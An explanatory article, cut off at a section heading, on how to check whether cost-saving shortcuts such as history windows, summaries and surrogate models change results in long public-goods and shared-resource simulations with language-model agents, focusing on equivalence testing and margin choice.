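# Checking shortcuts in long simulations of cooperating AI agents against full-fidelity runs

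## What are the shortcuts, and what would make one valid?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play games. An experimenter describes the rules in a text prompt, asks the model for a move, works out what every player has earned and includes the outcome in the next prompt. A program that runs in this loop and acts on the model's answers is called an agent. In recent years, researchers have set groups of agents to play games in which each player gains by being selfish but the group gains by cooperating. Some want to know how AI systems will behave when many of them share a task or a resource, while others want to use agents in place of people in experiments. The cost of these experiments rises steeply with the number of rounds, so researchers shorten what the agents read, or query the model less often, and hope that the results stay the same. For short runs,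 they can check by running the experiment with and without the shortcut and comparing the results.

### A game that needs many rounds

A standard example is the public goods game, here in the version that Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted from an experiment on humans. Seven agents each receive 20 points a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and share it out equally, whoever paid in. With endowment *e*, contribution *c*ᵢ, multiplier α and *N* agents, agent *i* earns

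πᵢ = (*e* − *c*ᵢ) + α(*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ)/*N*, where *n* = *N*.

Each point put in the pool returns about 0.23 points to its giver and 1.6 to the group in total. All seven members end the round with 32 points if everyone gives everything, compared with 20 if nobody gives. A lone free-rider among six full contributors ends with about 47. Each member therefore earns the most by giving nothing, whatever the others do, even though everyone is better off when all contribute than when nobody does.

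Each round, the agents also choose between two institutions, each with its own pool. Members of the sanctioning institution get 20 more points to use on one another, and each point used either rewards another member by one point or fines them three. The sanction-free institution has no rewards or fines. The outcome of interest is the cooperation rate, which can be measured as the average share of the endowment that agents contribute. This rate can differ widely between models. Over 15 rounds, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 points on average, and o1-mini contributed 5.4.

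Other experiments reverse the dilemma by letting agents take from a shared resource. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish in its standard setting. The fish they leave double by the next round, up to the lake's capacity. Together, the agents can take 50 units a round indefinitely, but if they keep taking more than the lake can replace, the stock shrinks until it collapses and the run ends.

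One round of either game reveals little about cooperation, because there is nothing yet to reciprocate. An agent can respond to a free-rider only after the free-riding, and the free-rider can change course only after that response. The effects of different institutions may also take many rounds to diverge. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024) had groups of four students play a public goods game for 40 rounds. Some groups could pay to cut a member's earnings, while others could only send disapproval points that cost nobody anything. The two kinds of group differed by about 5 lab dollars out of a possible 80 over rounds 1 to 7, which is well within chance, and by about 33 over rounds 34 to 40. A seven-round experiment would have suggested that disapproval works about as well as fines. Differences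 may emerge sooner or later among AI agents than among these students, but a short run can't show when.

Collapse can also come late and without warning. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to coordinate without talking, includes shared-resource games of 120 rounds instead of the usual 12. In a pollution scenario, half the runs had ended by round 28, so a 12-round experiment would have stopped with at least half still intact. The agents had been harvesting almost exactly the sustainable half of the pool until, in a single round, they divided up the whole pool.

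Few experiments run long enough to catch such things. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *The Memory Curse* that most earlier work on language models in repeated games stopped at 10 rounds or fewer. Their own games run for up to 500.

### What a long run costs

Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. Suppose *n* agents each add *k* tokens to a common record every round, and every agent rereads the whole record before it moves. After *t* rounds the record holds *nkt* tokens. All *n* agents read it, so together they read *n*²*kt* tokens for that round. Over *T* rounds, they read a total of *n*²*kT*(*T* + 1)/2 tokens, or roughly *n*²*kT*²/2.

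The number of tokens agents read grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, because each agent rereads the full history every round. If five agents each write 100 tokens a round, enough for a move and a few sentences of talk, together they read about 3 million tokens in a 50-round game and about 312 million in a 500-round game. Games with identical settings can turn out differently, so one game isn't enough to compare two institutions. Running 40 games of 500 rounds for each institution would take about 25 billion tokens.

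If each agent sees only the last *w* rounds, the total becomes about *n*²*kwT*, which grows linearly with *T*. With a 20-round window, the 500-round game needs about 25 million tokens, less than a tenth of the full amount. At 50 rounds, the same window saves only a little over a third. The window therefore saves the most in long games, where a full run for comparison is hardest to carry out.

Providers reduce the cost of rereading the history with prompt caching. They store the processed form of text that the model has already read and charge less when a new prompt opens with the same text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal rate, the full 500-round game costs about as much as 31 million ordinary tokens, which is not far from the 25 million of the windowed game. The windowed game gains little from caching because a sliding window changes the opening of the history every round. Caching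 lowers the price but does not shorten the history. Anthropic's pricing documentation includes cached tokens in a request's total input. By round 500, each agent's history in the example is 250,000 tokens long. All of it has to fit into the model's context window, the most text it can process at once, and the model has to attend to it when choosing a move.

### Full runs and shortcuts

In a full-fidelity run, or full run, every agent is the language model that the study names. The experimenter queries each agent at every step, with its whole uncompressed history in the prompt. The whole history is everything the rules of the game let that agent observe, so a run can still be full if the rules hide the other players' identities. A shortcut is any change that makes long runs practical by giving agents less history or by querying the model less often.

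Truncation, the simplest shortcut, keeps the most recent rounds and drops the rest. At round 300, an agent with a 20-round window reads rounds 280 to 299 verbatim. It loses everything older, including how a feud began and who kept their word in the opening rounds, unless some trace of it survives in what the agents have done or said since.

Summarisation replaces part of the history with a shorter text, usually written by a language model. Every few rounds, the model combines the old summary and the latest rounds into a new summary that replaces both. An event from round 3 can still appear in the summary at round 300, but only if every rewrite in between keeps it. A 500-token summary plus the last five rounds would reduce the reading in the 500-round example to about 7.5 million tokens, not counting the tokens used to write the summaries. Some systems add a search step. *The Energy Society*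 (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents in Generative Agents, a well-known simulated town, store their experiences as text, retrieve the ones that seem relevant and write higher-level reflections on them. Such an agent sees a mixture of old records and later interpretation that changes from one decision to the next.

A surrogate replaces most queries to the language model. The experimenter fits a simpler model to a sample of the language model's decisions, then uses it to make the agents' decisions. For the public goods game, it might be a formula that predicts an agent's next contribution from its own last contribution and the group's average. Once fitted, the surrogate needs very little computation per round. It includes only the variables its builder chose, so an agent's promise in round 12 has no effect on its predictions unless promises are among them. In one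 intermediate approach, *APS* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model throughout but queries it only for selected agents each round and applies their answers to similar agents.

Checking any of these shortcuts requires full runs, but even runs used as baselines often leave out part of the history. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues show their agents only the previous five rounds. Hansen and colleagues' baseline, a 30-round survival game, gives each agent its own last ten rounds and the five latest memory entries of every other agent. The prompt in the fishery of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) includes harvests and public messages from the previous round only. *SODE* (2026) shows agents the current match in full but summarises earlier episodes as anonymous counts of how often players cooperated or defected. Even Zheng and colleagues, who carefully define a full reference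 simulation and query every agent in every round, limit the prompt to an agent's profile, its previous decision and a digest of its neighbours' choices.

These are reasonable design choices. An agent with a five-round memory is worth studying, and the anonymous counts in *SODE* are useful because they stop agents from building reputations. But showing that a three-round window matches a five-round baseline doesn't tell a researcher how agents would have behaved with the complete record. The work of Liu and colleagues has the same gap, since its longest window is 80 rounds in games of up to 500.

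### Three standards of sameness

Social scientists who build simulations were asking what counts as "the same result" long before language models. *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) describes an attempt to make one program reproduce the results of another, written by different people. The target was Robert Axelrod's model of culture, in which villages on a grid copy traits from their neighbours, and are more likely to copy those they already resemble. The other program was Sugarscape, a much larger artificial society, which its builders simplified for the purpose. The exercise produced three standards for comparing results: numerical identity, distributional equivalence and relational equivalence.

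Numerical identity means exactly the same numbers. Axtell and colleagues do not expect it of any model with a random element, and language-model agents usually have one at every move, because the model draws its answer from several likely ones. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, point out that even the same program on the same machine with the same parameters may not produce the same numbers twice. The standard is unusable for cooperation rates because even two full runs will not meet it. Its one modest use is to catch bugs. A 20-round window in a 15-round game deletes nothing, so given the moves of a full run, it should produce the same prompts, character for character.

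Distributional equivalence means that full runs and shortcut runs produce the same distribution of outcomes. To test it, a researcher could run the public goods game 40 times in full and 40 times with summaries, record the cooperation rate over the last ten rounds of each game, and check whether both sets of 40 could have come from the same distribution. With few enough runs, almost any two sets will pass, so the statistics need care. Comparing averages is not enough. If half the full runs end in complete cooperation and half in collapse, while every group under summaries contributes half, both averages are 50 per cent. The runs with summaries would then suggest that groups never collapse, although half of them do in the full runs.

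Relational equivalence requires only that the results have the same relation to each other in the shortcut as in the full-fidelity run. For example, a study might assign some groups to the sanctioning institution and others to the sanction-free one. The invented cooperation rates below show two ways a shortcut can go wrong.

| | Sanctioning | Sanction-free |
|---|---|---|
| Full runs | 80% | 50% |
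| 20-round window | 60% | 30% |
| Rewritten summary | 45% | 55% |

The window produces the wrong numbers throughout but ranks the institutions correctly, with sanctions still adding 30 points. That may be enough for a paper claiming that sanctions help, but not for one claiming that groups with sanctions contribute four-fifths of what they have. The summary is closer than the window to the full runs in the sanction-free column, but it is unusable for either paper because it reverses the ranking.

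Both kinds of change occur in real experiments. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports the same collaborative task at 10, 20 and 30 rounds. The number of completed tasks changed a lot (for OpenAI's o3, from about 15 in the shortest runs to about 80 in the longest), but the ordering of the models mostly held. That experiment varied the horizon and used no shortcut, but the pattern is the same as in the window's row. In the public goods results of Liu and colleagues, the ordering reversed. With a one-round window, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 0 per cent of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 47 per cent, and with an 80-round window the figures were 53 and 5 per cent.

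The culture models met the standard for matching relations but not the one for matching distributions. Eleven of twelve comparisons between the two programs showed no statistical difference. The twelfth showed one on the largest grid in the exercise, 20 by 20, where Axelrod's model left 16.25 distinct cultures on average and the adapted Sugarscape left 9.23. Yet in both programs the number of cultures rose from the small grid to the middle one and fell again on the large one, which was the result Axelrod cared about.

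The cause was the order of play. Sugarscape let every village act once before any acted twice, while Axelrod's program picked one at random each time. The team had noticed this difference beforehand but judged it too small to bother with. It had no visible effect on the 5 by 5 and 10 by 10 grids, and once the team removed it, the results on the large grid matched as well. A shortcut that passes a check on a small, short simulation may likewise change the results of a large, long one.

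It follows that a shortcut can be valid only for a particular claim. Wilensky and Rand add that one must choose which outputs to compare and when. Most of a simulation's output is irrelevant to its purpose. If the claim is about contributions, for example, the agents' exact sentences need not match. One can compare the final state, a few intermediate points or the whole run. In the fishery, a shortcut could give the right share of collapsed lakes at round 100 but put the collapses at round 15 instead of round 80. This error would not matter for a claim about survival, but it would make the shortcut useless for a claim about early warning.

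Relational equivalence also deserves some suspicion, because it is the easiest standard to meet and covers only the relations that somebody has checked. A window that preserves the ranking of two institutions may not preserve the place of a third, particularly one that depends on long memory, such as a rule that expels members for offences committed 50 rounds ago. A uniform shift can also hide differences between institutions by pushing their results down to zero. If the window in the table took off 50 points instead of 20, the sanction-free groups would be at zero, and any worse institution would look equally good.

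### Fidelity to the simulation and resemblance to people

This section concerns whether a shortcut reproduces the full simulation. Whether the full simulation resembles human beings is a separate question, and the older literature treated it as one. Axtell and colleagues wrote that testing two models for equivalence would not replace checking either against the world. Zheng and colleagues describe their own reference runs as a computational target, "not a claim about true human behavior".

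The evidence on the second question is mixed. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had agents play a networked Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses between cooperating with its neighbours and exploiting them. Hundreds of people had already played the same game. The best-fitting of nine models reproduced the early decline of cooperation and its later levelling off, but not the behaviour of individual people. On a regular grid, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.170 among humans and 0.069 among agents, and the agents also responded differently to their neighbours' choices. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found something similar in the public goods game. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as human players do (18.7 points against 18.3), but humans handed out more punishments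 than rewards, while every language model did the opposite.

A perfect shortcut would reproduce these discrepancies. If the full agents are too uniform, the shortcut's agents should be too uniform by the same amount. A change can also bring a simulation closer to human behavior but further from the full-fidelity run. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of their agents with players that chose at random, the correlation with the human cooperation curve on the irregular network rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Random players take very little compute, but to be a valid shortcut the mixture has to match the runs in which the language model made every choice, and a better match with the human curve is not evidence that it does.

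## How can one show that a shortcut makes no difference that matters?

Two batches of full runs with identical settings rarely produce the same average cooperation rate, since one chance selfish move in an early round can change how everyone plays afterwards. Researchers therefore need to measure how much batches of full runs differ from one another before comparing them with shortcut runs. If two batches of 30 full runs typically differ by four percentage points, a four-point gap between full runs and shortcut runs is no evidence that the shortcut changed anything.

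### Testing a simulation against itself

In *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) made this kind of check before judging anyone else's results. They wanted to reproduce a 2016 simulation by Wah and Wellman, in which a fast trader profits from price differences between two stock exchanges. For each experiment, Wah and Wellman had published the other traders' average gains over 50,000 runs, but not the spread around that average. The obvious method was to write a new program, run it 50,000 times and compare its average with the published one using a t-test, the standard test for averages.

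They first tried the method on their own program. They ran it 500,000 times per experiment, set aside 50,000 runs to stand in for the published figure, and drew a comparison sample of the same size from the rest. Both samples came from the same code with the same settings, so a test at the 5 per cent level should have rejected a match about 5 per cent of the time. Across 32 experiments of 1,000 trials each, it rejected a match 17.0 to 48.8 per cent of the time.

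The bottom of that range arises because the t-test treats the published average as exact, although it has as much sampling error as the new one. The difference between the two averages therefore has twice the variance that the test assumes, which raises the rate of false alarms from 5 to about 17 per cent. The higher rates probably arise because the runs were not fully independent. Each set of 100 runs shared one assignment of strategies to traders, and a correlation of only 0.03 among them would raise the rate to 49 per cent.

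The team switched to a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing repeatedly from the data. They drew 500 whole groups of 100 runs at random and took the average. They repeated this 1,000 times and checked whether the target fell within the middle 95 per cent of those averages. The false-alarm rate dropped to between 4.7 and 7.8 per cent.

A researcher with 40 full runs can do something similar without any new runs by splitting the 40 at random into two sets of 20, applying the planned comparison, and repeating this with many different splits. If the comparison keeps finding differences between sets of full runs, its results for a shortcut can't be trusted.

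### Counting runs, not decisions

It is even easier to mistake related results for independent ones with cooperation data. Thirty games with seven agents and 50 rounds contain 10,500 decisions, but the agents in a game react to one another, so one group may cooperate throughout while another stops cooperating in round 5. If each run has *m* decisions with an average correlation of ρ between them, *N* decisions carry about as much information as *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 350 decisions per run and a correlation of 0.2, the 10,500 decisions carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. A test that treats all 10,500 as independent will find "significant" differences even between two batches of full runs.

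The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as its average cooperation rate over the last ten rounds, and count each run as one observation. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, do this in a game where agents exchange opinions and choose whom to listen to. They have 540 runs of 50 agents each and use a sample size of 540.

What varies between runs also matters. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a new random seed changes the starting network and which agents are language models, but the agents' personas and starting opinions stay the same within a topic. They point out that their confidence intervals therefore leave out the variation that would come from using a different set of people. Likewise, a shortcut that matches full runs with one set of personas may not match them with another. For a claim about language models in general, each observation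 should be a model rather than a run. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares two ways of reading information out of a model's internal activity, averages over seeds and then counts ten models as ten observations.

More measurements from a single run can't replace additional runs. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares designs for a type of language model, includes two training runs of one design that differed only in their random seed. Their prediction errors differed by 0.013, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.005 to 0.021. This difference between the runs is real, but it can't be due to the design, because both runs used the same one.

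### Failing to find a difference

Even with the right unit, a conventional test is the wrong way to show agreement. Its null hypothesis is that nothing differs, and a small number of runs will seldom provide enough evidence to reject it. Axtell and colleagues relied on such tests to compare their two culture models and acknowledged this problem.

Nine of the twelve comparisons used ten runs of each program and the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one program's results tend to be higher than the other's. Ten runs on each side make 100 possible pairings, and the difference is significant only if one program has the higher value in at least 77 of them. None of the nine comparisons reached 77, and in five of them every run of both programs had ended with a single culture anyway.

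For the other three comparisons, Axtell and colleagues had 40 runs of each program and used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each possible value, the test compares the share of each program's runs at or below that value, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. With 40 runs each, any gap up to 0.304 passes. The gaps were 0.225 on the smallest grid, 0.175 on the middle one and 0.5 on the largest, which failed. A gap of 0.225 means that, for some number of cultures, nine more of one program's 40 runs ended with that many or fewer. Two batches of 40 runs from the same program would show a gap of a little under 0.2 on average, so the two smaller gaps are about what identical programs would produce, but moderately different programs could easily produce them too.

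Axtell and colleagues wrote that this logic gives investigators an incentive to use small samples, since fewer runs mean a better chance of "establishing equivalence". The incentive is stronger still for shortcuts, because anyone who needs one is already short of full runs. Their closing section says only that specifying what counts as equivalent is "by no means trivial". The constructive proposal is in a footnote: reverse the null hypothesis, so that the researcher has to reject the claim that the models differ. Since no finite number of runs can prove a difference of exactly zero, the footnote adds a tolerance of "X percent", set by convention or to suit the context, and suggests the bootstrap for the calculations. (It words the null hypothesis as a difference of no more than X. For the reversal to work, it has to be a difference of at least X.)

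Later work on simulations mostly kept the conventional tests. In *Parallelization Strategies for Spatial Agent-Based Models*, Fachada, Lopes and colleagues (2015) spread a predator-prey simulation over several processor cores. They warn that such a conversion, meant only to make a simulation faster, can also alter its behaviour by changing the order of events or the rounding, and they mention a team that failed to reproduce its own model after converting it. A companion paper, *Model-independent comparison of simulation output* (2015), reports that the different versions "could not be considered misaligned". The wording is clumsy but correct, because a non-significant result does not show that the versions match.

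### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person who claims agreement. The researcher first fixes an equivalence margin, δ. The null hypothesis is that the shortcut lowers or raises the cooperation rate by at least δ. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests these two possibilities separately at the 5 per cent level. The researcher can claim equivalence only if the data reject both. No correction for running two tests is necessary, because a shortcut can't lower and raise cooperation at the same time.

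Suppose that average cooperation is 0.62 in 30 full runs and 0.59 in 30 shortcut runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between runs in each arm, and that the margin is 0.10. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The difference is 0.59 − 0.62 = −0.03. Its standard error is 0.20 × √(2/30), or about 0.052.
2. To rule out a drop of 0.10 or more, divide the distance from −0.10 to −0.03 by the standard error. This gives 1.36, short of the 1.67 that the test requires.
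3. To rule out a rise of 0.10 or more, divide the distance from −0.03 to 0.10 by the standard error. This gives 2.52, which is enough.

Thirty runs are too few to tell whether the shortcut makes a difference. The data do not show equivalence, because they rule out a rise of 0.10 but not a drop of 0.10. They do not show a difference either, because −0.03 is well within one standard error of zero.

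The same result can be read from a 90 per cent confidence interval, which leaves 5 per cent on either side. The shortcut passes if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ. Here is the example again with the same averages and more runs:

| Runs in each arm | 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion at a margin of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.116 to 0.056 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |
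| 100 | −0.077 to 0.017 | Equivalent |
| 400 | −0.053 to −0.007 | Equivalent, with a small but real difference |

In the last row, the difference would be significant in a conventional test. That doesn't contradict the equivalence test, because the shortcut does lower cooperation, but by less than the study's tolerance.

Before starting, researchers can calculate how many runs they need. If the shortcut makes no difference, they need about 2*s*²(1.645 + 1.282)²/δ² runs in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of passing, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. In the example, that is 69 runs per arm, or about 100 if the true difference is −0.03. Halving the margin δ quadruples the number needed, to about 274 when the true difference is zero.

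Shortcut runs take little compute, so a study can use more of them and fewer full runs. For example, 38 full runs with 400 shortcut runs give about the same chance of passing as 69 of each. Keeping that chance still takes roughly 35 full runs, however many shortcut runs are added, because with fewer the full runs' own average would be too uncertain. In the five-agent game from the previous section, 38 full runs use about 120 million tokens at 50 rounds each and about 12 billion at 500 rounds each.

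Very small samples can pass an equivalence test if the runs happen to be alike. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), on the limits of step-by-step reasoning in language models, reports equivalence within 5 per cent from three run-level averages per condition. It calls the result "suggestive" and recommends a test on 5,000 individual problems instead. Three runs can be especially misleading in games that end in either full cooperation or collapse. If each outcome is equally likely, all three runs will end the same way a quarter of the time, and the results will appear not to vary between runs.

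### Choosing the margin

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, so researchers have to justify the one they choose. The margin should be the largest difference that would not change the study's conclusion, so a natural starting point is the size of the effect under study. Suppose that fines raise cooperation by 0.30 in full runs. If a shortcut shifts the cooperation level under each institution by less than 0.10, the effect stays above 0.10 and can't change direction. If fines add only 0.15, the same margin would allow a reversal, so the shift in each level would have to stay below 0.075.

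*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) used an equivalence margin that was small compared with the difference it reported. People rated how far ten models' answers departed from experts' reference answers. Two models scored 47 and 49 per cent, and the other eight scored between 78 and 81. A conventional test found no significant difference among the eight. The team did not take this as evidence of equivalence, so they ran TOST on all 28 pairs of those models with a margin of 5 points, compared with a gap of 28 points between the two groups. Every pair passed, and 24 also passed with a margin of 3 points.

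Another approach is to base the margin on the ordinary variation in the data. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allows 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because that is about 0.2 standard deviations. A margin that small is practical with large numbers of translated segments, but a simulation study would need about 430 runs in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of passing. Ordinary variation is also a weak justification on its own, since a game would get a generous margin merely because its outcomes are erratic.

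It seems best to use both kinds of information, as *Making two action heads agree* (2026) does for control systems that choose actions through two separate output modules. In control cases where the true effect had to be zero, noise alone produced apparent effects of up to 1.44 per cent. The weakest effect counted as real was 5.93 per cent. The paper's margin of 2 per cent lies between these figures. For a shortcut, the lower figure would come from comparing full runs with each other, and the upper one would be the smallest treatment effect that the researchers hope to report. If noise is larger than that effect, they need more runs before they can set a useful margin.

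It also matters that researchers set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they can nearly always find one that the results pass. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, raising the margin from 0.02 to 0.03 increased the number of equivalent pairs of designs from five out of ten to all ten. The study also includes a negative control, a different kind of design that ought to fail the test. Its prediction error was 0.033 lower than that of the best of the others, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.025 to 0.041, so it fails at 0.03 but would have passed at 0.05, the most generous margin in the study. An experimenter testing shortcuts could likewise include one that is almost certainly too crude, such as a one-round window, and distrust any margin at which it passes.

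Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers should stop testing against a fixed margin, because it is so hard to justify, and instead report the smallest margin that the data support. This margin is a 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the size of the true difference. With TOST, it is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90 per cent confidence interval. In the example above, it is 0.116 with 30 runs and 0.077 with 100. Readers can then compare the bound with the error that their own claims can tolerate.

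The idea dates from the 1970s, and critics have called it too informal to confirm anything. One objection is that the data always reject a hypothesis chosen in this way, so rejecting it means nothing. Another is that an identical repeat of the experiment would reject it only half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that the bound should be judged by how useful it is for making decisions. If the harm from a shortcut grows with its error, we can be 95 per cent confident that the harm is no greater than an error equal to the bound would cause.

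That is a good answer for readers who already know what error they can tolerate, but it doesn't stop a researcher from seeing a bound of 0.116 and then deciding that 0.12 was tolerable all along. *Making two action heads agree* avoids this problem by reporting the bound next to the result for a margin fixed in advance.

The researcher also has to fix the confidence level in advance, unless they use e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a value of 20 is strong evidence against it. Koobs and Koning use e-values to build a whole curve of bounds, from which a reader may choose after seeing the data. E-values would also suit expensive simulations. Researchers can multiply e-values from independent studies, so two laboratories with 20 full runs each could pool their evidence. Another version handles data that arrive one run at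 a time, which lets a researcher stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With ordinary TOST, adding runs until the test passes makes false claims of equivalence more likely.

### What equal means can hide

All these calculations compare averages, so they can miss differences in how outcomes are distributed. In the earlier example, the full runs split evenly between complete cooperation and collapse, while the shortcut runs all end at 0.5. With 100 runs in each arm, the 90 per cent interval for the difference in means is about ±0.083, so the two arms count as equivalent under TOST with a margin of 0.10. The Mann-Whitney test doesn't reveal the difference either, however many runs there are, because half the full runs rank below every shortcut run and half rank above, so neither arm tends to be higher. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is 0.5, which is significant with 40 runs in each arm but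 not with ten, where the gap would have to reach 0.7.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced language models that score research proposals with newer versions. One of these, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93 per cent of 300 proposals the same score. Its average differed from the previous version's by 0.45 standard deviations. A simple correction could have fixed that difference, but no correction could restore the lost distinctions between proposals, and 59 per cent of the proposals selected as the top 30 per cent changed. A shortcut that shifts every group towards typical behaviour would similarly erase differences between groups in a cooperation study.

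Plotting every run is the easiest safeguard. For a formal check, one can set a margin for the distance between the two distributions. One such distance, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap, ignores how far apart the results are. If every full run ended at exactly 0.50 and every shortcut run at 0.51, the gap would be 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which one would have to move the runs of one arm to make them match the other. It would be 0.01 here and 0.5 for the divided full runs. Because it is in the same units as the cooperation rate, a margin for it is easier to justify.

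Neither distance can be negative, and chance makes both larger than zero even between two batches of full runs. An observed distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large it usually is between full runs. To claim equivalence, a researcher can resample whole runs with the bootstrap and check that the upper end of the resulting range of distances is below the margin.

If collapse is what matters, the share of runs that collapse can be the outcome to compare. This takes many runs, because each one contributes only a yes or a no. When about half the runs collapse, it takes about 430 runs with the shortcut and 430 without it to show that the shortcut changes that share by less than 10 percentage points.

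Most studies have several outcomes, such as the final cooperation rate, the inequality between agents and the round in which cooperation first breaks down. As Fachada and colleagues discuss, each additional conventional test adds a chance of a false alarm, and the standard corrections often assume independent outcomes, but measurements from the same run are not independent. In equivalence testing, if a shortcut must pass on every outcome, extra tests don't make a false claim of equivalence more likely, but they make it harder for a good shortcut to pass. A good shortcut with an 80 per cent chance of passing on each of five independent outcomes has a 33 per cent chance of passing on all five. Raising the chance of passing on all five to 80 per cent takes about 108 runs in each arm instead of 69, though fewer are needed if the outcomes are correlated.

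Fachada and colleagues propose principal component analysis, which condenses a simulation's whole output into a few uncorrelated measures. Researchers don't have to guess in advance where two versions might differ, so the method is good for finding unexpected discrepancies. It is less useful for showing equivalence, because a component might mix contributions in round 12 with punishments in round 40, and nobody could explain how large a difference in that mixture would have to be to matter.

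### Matching the effect instead of the level

Many cooperation studies measure a difference between conditions, such as games with and without fines. The most direct check for these studies is whether the shortcut preserves that difference. To test this, one can subtract the effect of fines in full runs from their effect in shortcut runs. TOST applies to this difference of differences in the same way, with a margin stated in terms of the effect.

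A shortcut can pass either kind of check and fail the other. A window that lowers cooperation by 20 points under both institutions fails on the level but passes on the effect. Now suppose that fines raise cooperation from 0.50 to 0.65 in full runs, but that with a summary, cooperation is 0.58 without fines and 0.57 with them. Both levels are within 0.10 of their full-run values, but fines no longer raise cooperation.

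Ratliff-Crain and colleagues' first replication of an experiment by Wah and Wellman lost the effect that the experiment was designed to measure. In the original, price information reached ordinary traders 400 time steps late, and adding a fast trader cut their average gains from 10,438 to 6,130. In the replication, their gains barely changed, from 12,011 to 12,007. Without the fast trader, the replication's figure was 15 per cent higher than the original's, an error that might have looked tolerable. After taking details from the original team's released code, Ratliff-Crain and colleagues reproduced the direction of most effects, but the levels still did not match wherever information was delayed.

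Testing the effect takes more runs because it requires four arms instead of two, and the errors of all four averages add up. With a standard deviation of 0.20 and a margin of 0.10, an 80 per cent chance of passing requires about 137 runs in each arm, or nearly 550 in total, half of them full. Matching runs can reduce this number. If each full run has a shortcut counterpart with the same personas and starting conditions, the researcher can analyse the differences within pairs, and a correlation of 0.5 between partners would halve the number of runs needed. The researcher would need a pilot experiment to measure how much correlation remains after 50 rounds of chance decisions.

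Zhang and Yang tested whether the old and new versions of their reviewers disagreed because they knew different things. They gave both versions the same facts and measured how much the gap between them changed, which is a difference of differences. The gap changed by 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.04 to 0.16. They reported that the data exclude changes of 0.143 standard deviations or more, but did not claim that the change was zero. A study of a shortcut could report its influence on a treatment effect in the same way.

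### Equivalence tests in simulations with language models

The closest precedent for checking a shortcut is probably *Shachi* (2025), which introduces a software framework for simulations with language-model agents. It rebuilds several published simulations in the framework and uses TOST to compare three of them with the original programs, with 30 samples per condition. Every comparison passed, with margins of 0.05 for accuracy on analogy puzzles, 2.0 for a skill rating in auctions and 0.20 for seven scores in role-played conversations.

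Some comparisons passed more convincingly than others. The average auction rating was 27.2 in the original and 26.2 in the new version, with a 90 per cent interval for the difference from −1.78 to −0.16. The rebuilt agents were measurably worse at bidding, but they passed because the allowed margin was larger than the original's standard deviation of 1.67. The role-play used one margin for scores with very different spreads. That margin was less than half a standard deviation for the knowledge score and more than five for the score on social rules, which could hardly fail. *Shachi* also describes 30 samples per condition as too expensive to collect for every task.

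Jiang and colleagues fixed a margin of 0.2 in advance when they tested whether the starting network matters in their opinion game. They measured the ratio of the population's total cost of disagreement and compromise to the lowest possible cost on the same network. They report equivalence for populations with no language models, where simple formulas update the opinions. In populations made up only of language models, the ratio varied about 60 times as much between runs. On gun control, the 95 per cent interval for the average of 30 such runs was ±0.34, which is wider than the margin. At that level of variation, showing equivalence would take roughly 350 runs for each type of network.

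No study of cooperation among language-model agents appears to have used TOST, and most would have too few runs for it. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) has 108 public goods games with ten agents each, spread over 36 conditions, so each condition has three runs. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) has five runs per condition in its test of whether agents give more when they can see one another's contributions. The agents gave about 60 per cent of their money when they could see contributions and 35 per cent when they could not. Five runs can be enough to detect a difference of 25 points. But with a standard deviation of 0.20, the 90 per cent interval is about ±0.24 with five runs in each arm and ±0.35 with three, so even a shortcut that reproduced the average exactly could not pass TOST at a margin of 0.10.

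## Does giving agents less history change whether they cooperate?

Giving agents less history greatly changes how often some models cooperate in some games, but has little or no effect in other cases. In the largest direct test of how the length of the visible history affects cooperation, Liu and colleagues had pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time when they could see the last two rounds and 20.6 per cent when they could see the last 80. Five other models cooperated in practically every round with either window.

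### Seven models, four games and nine windows

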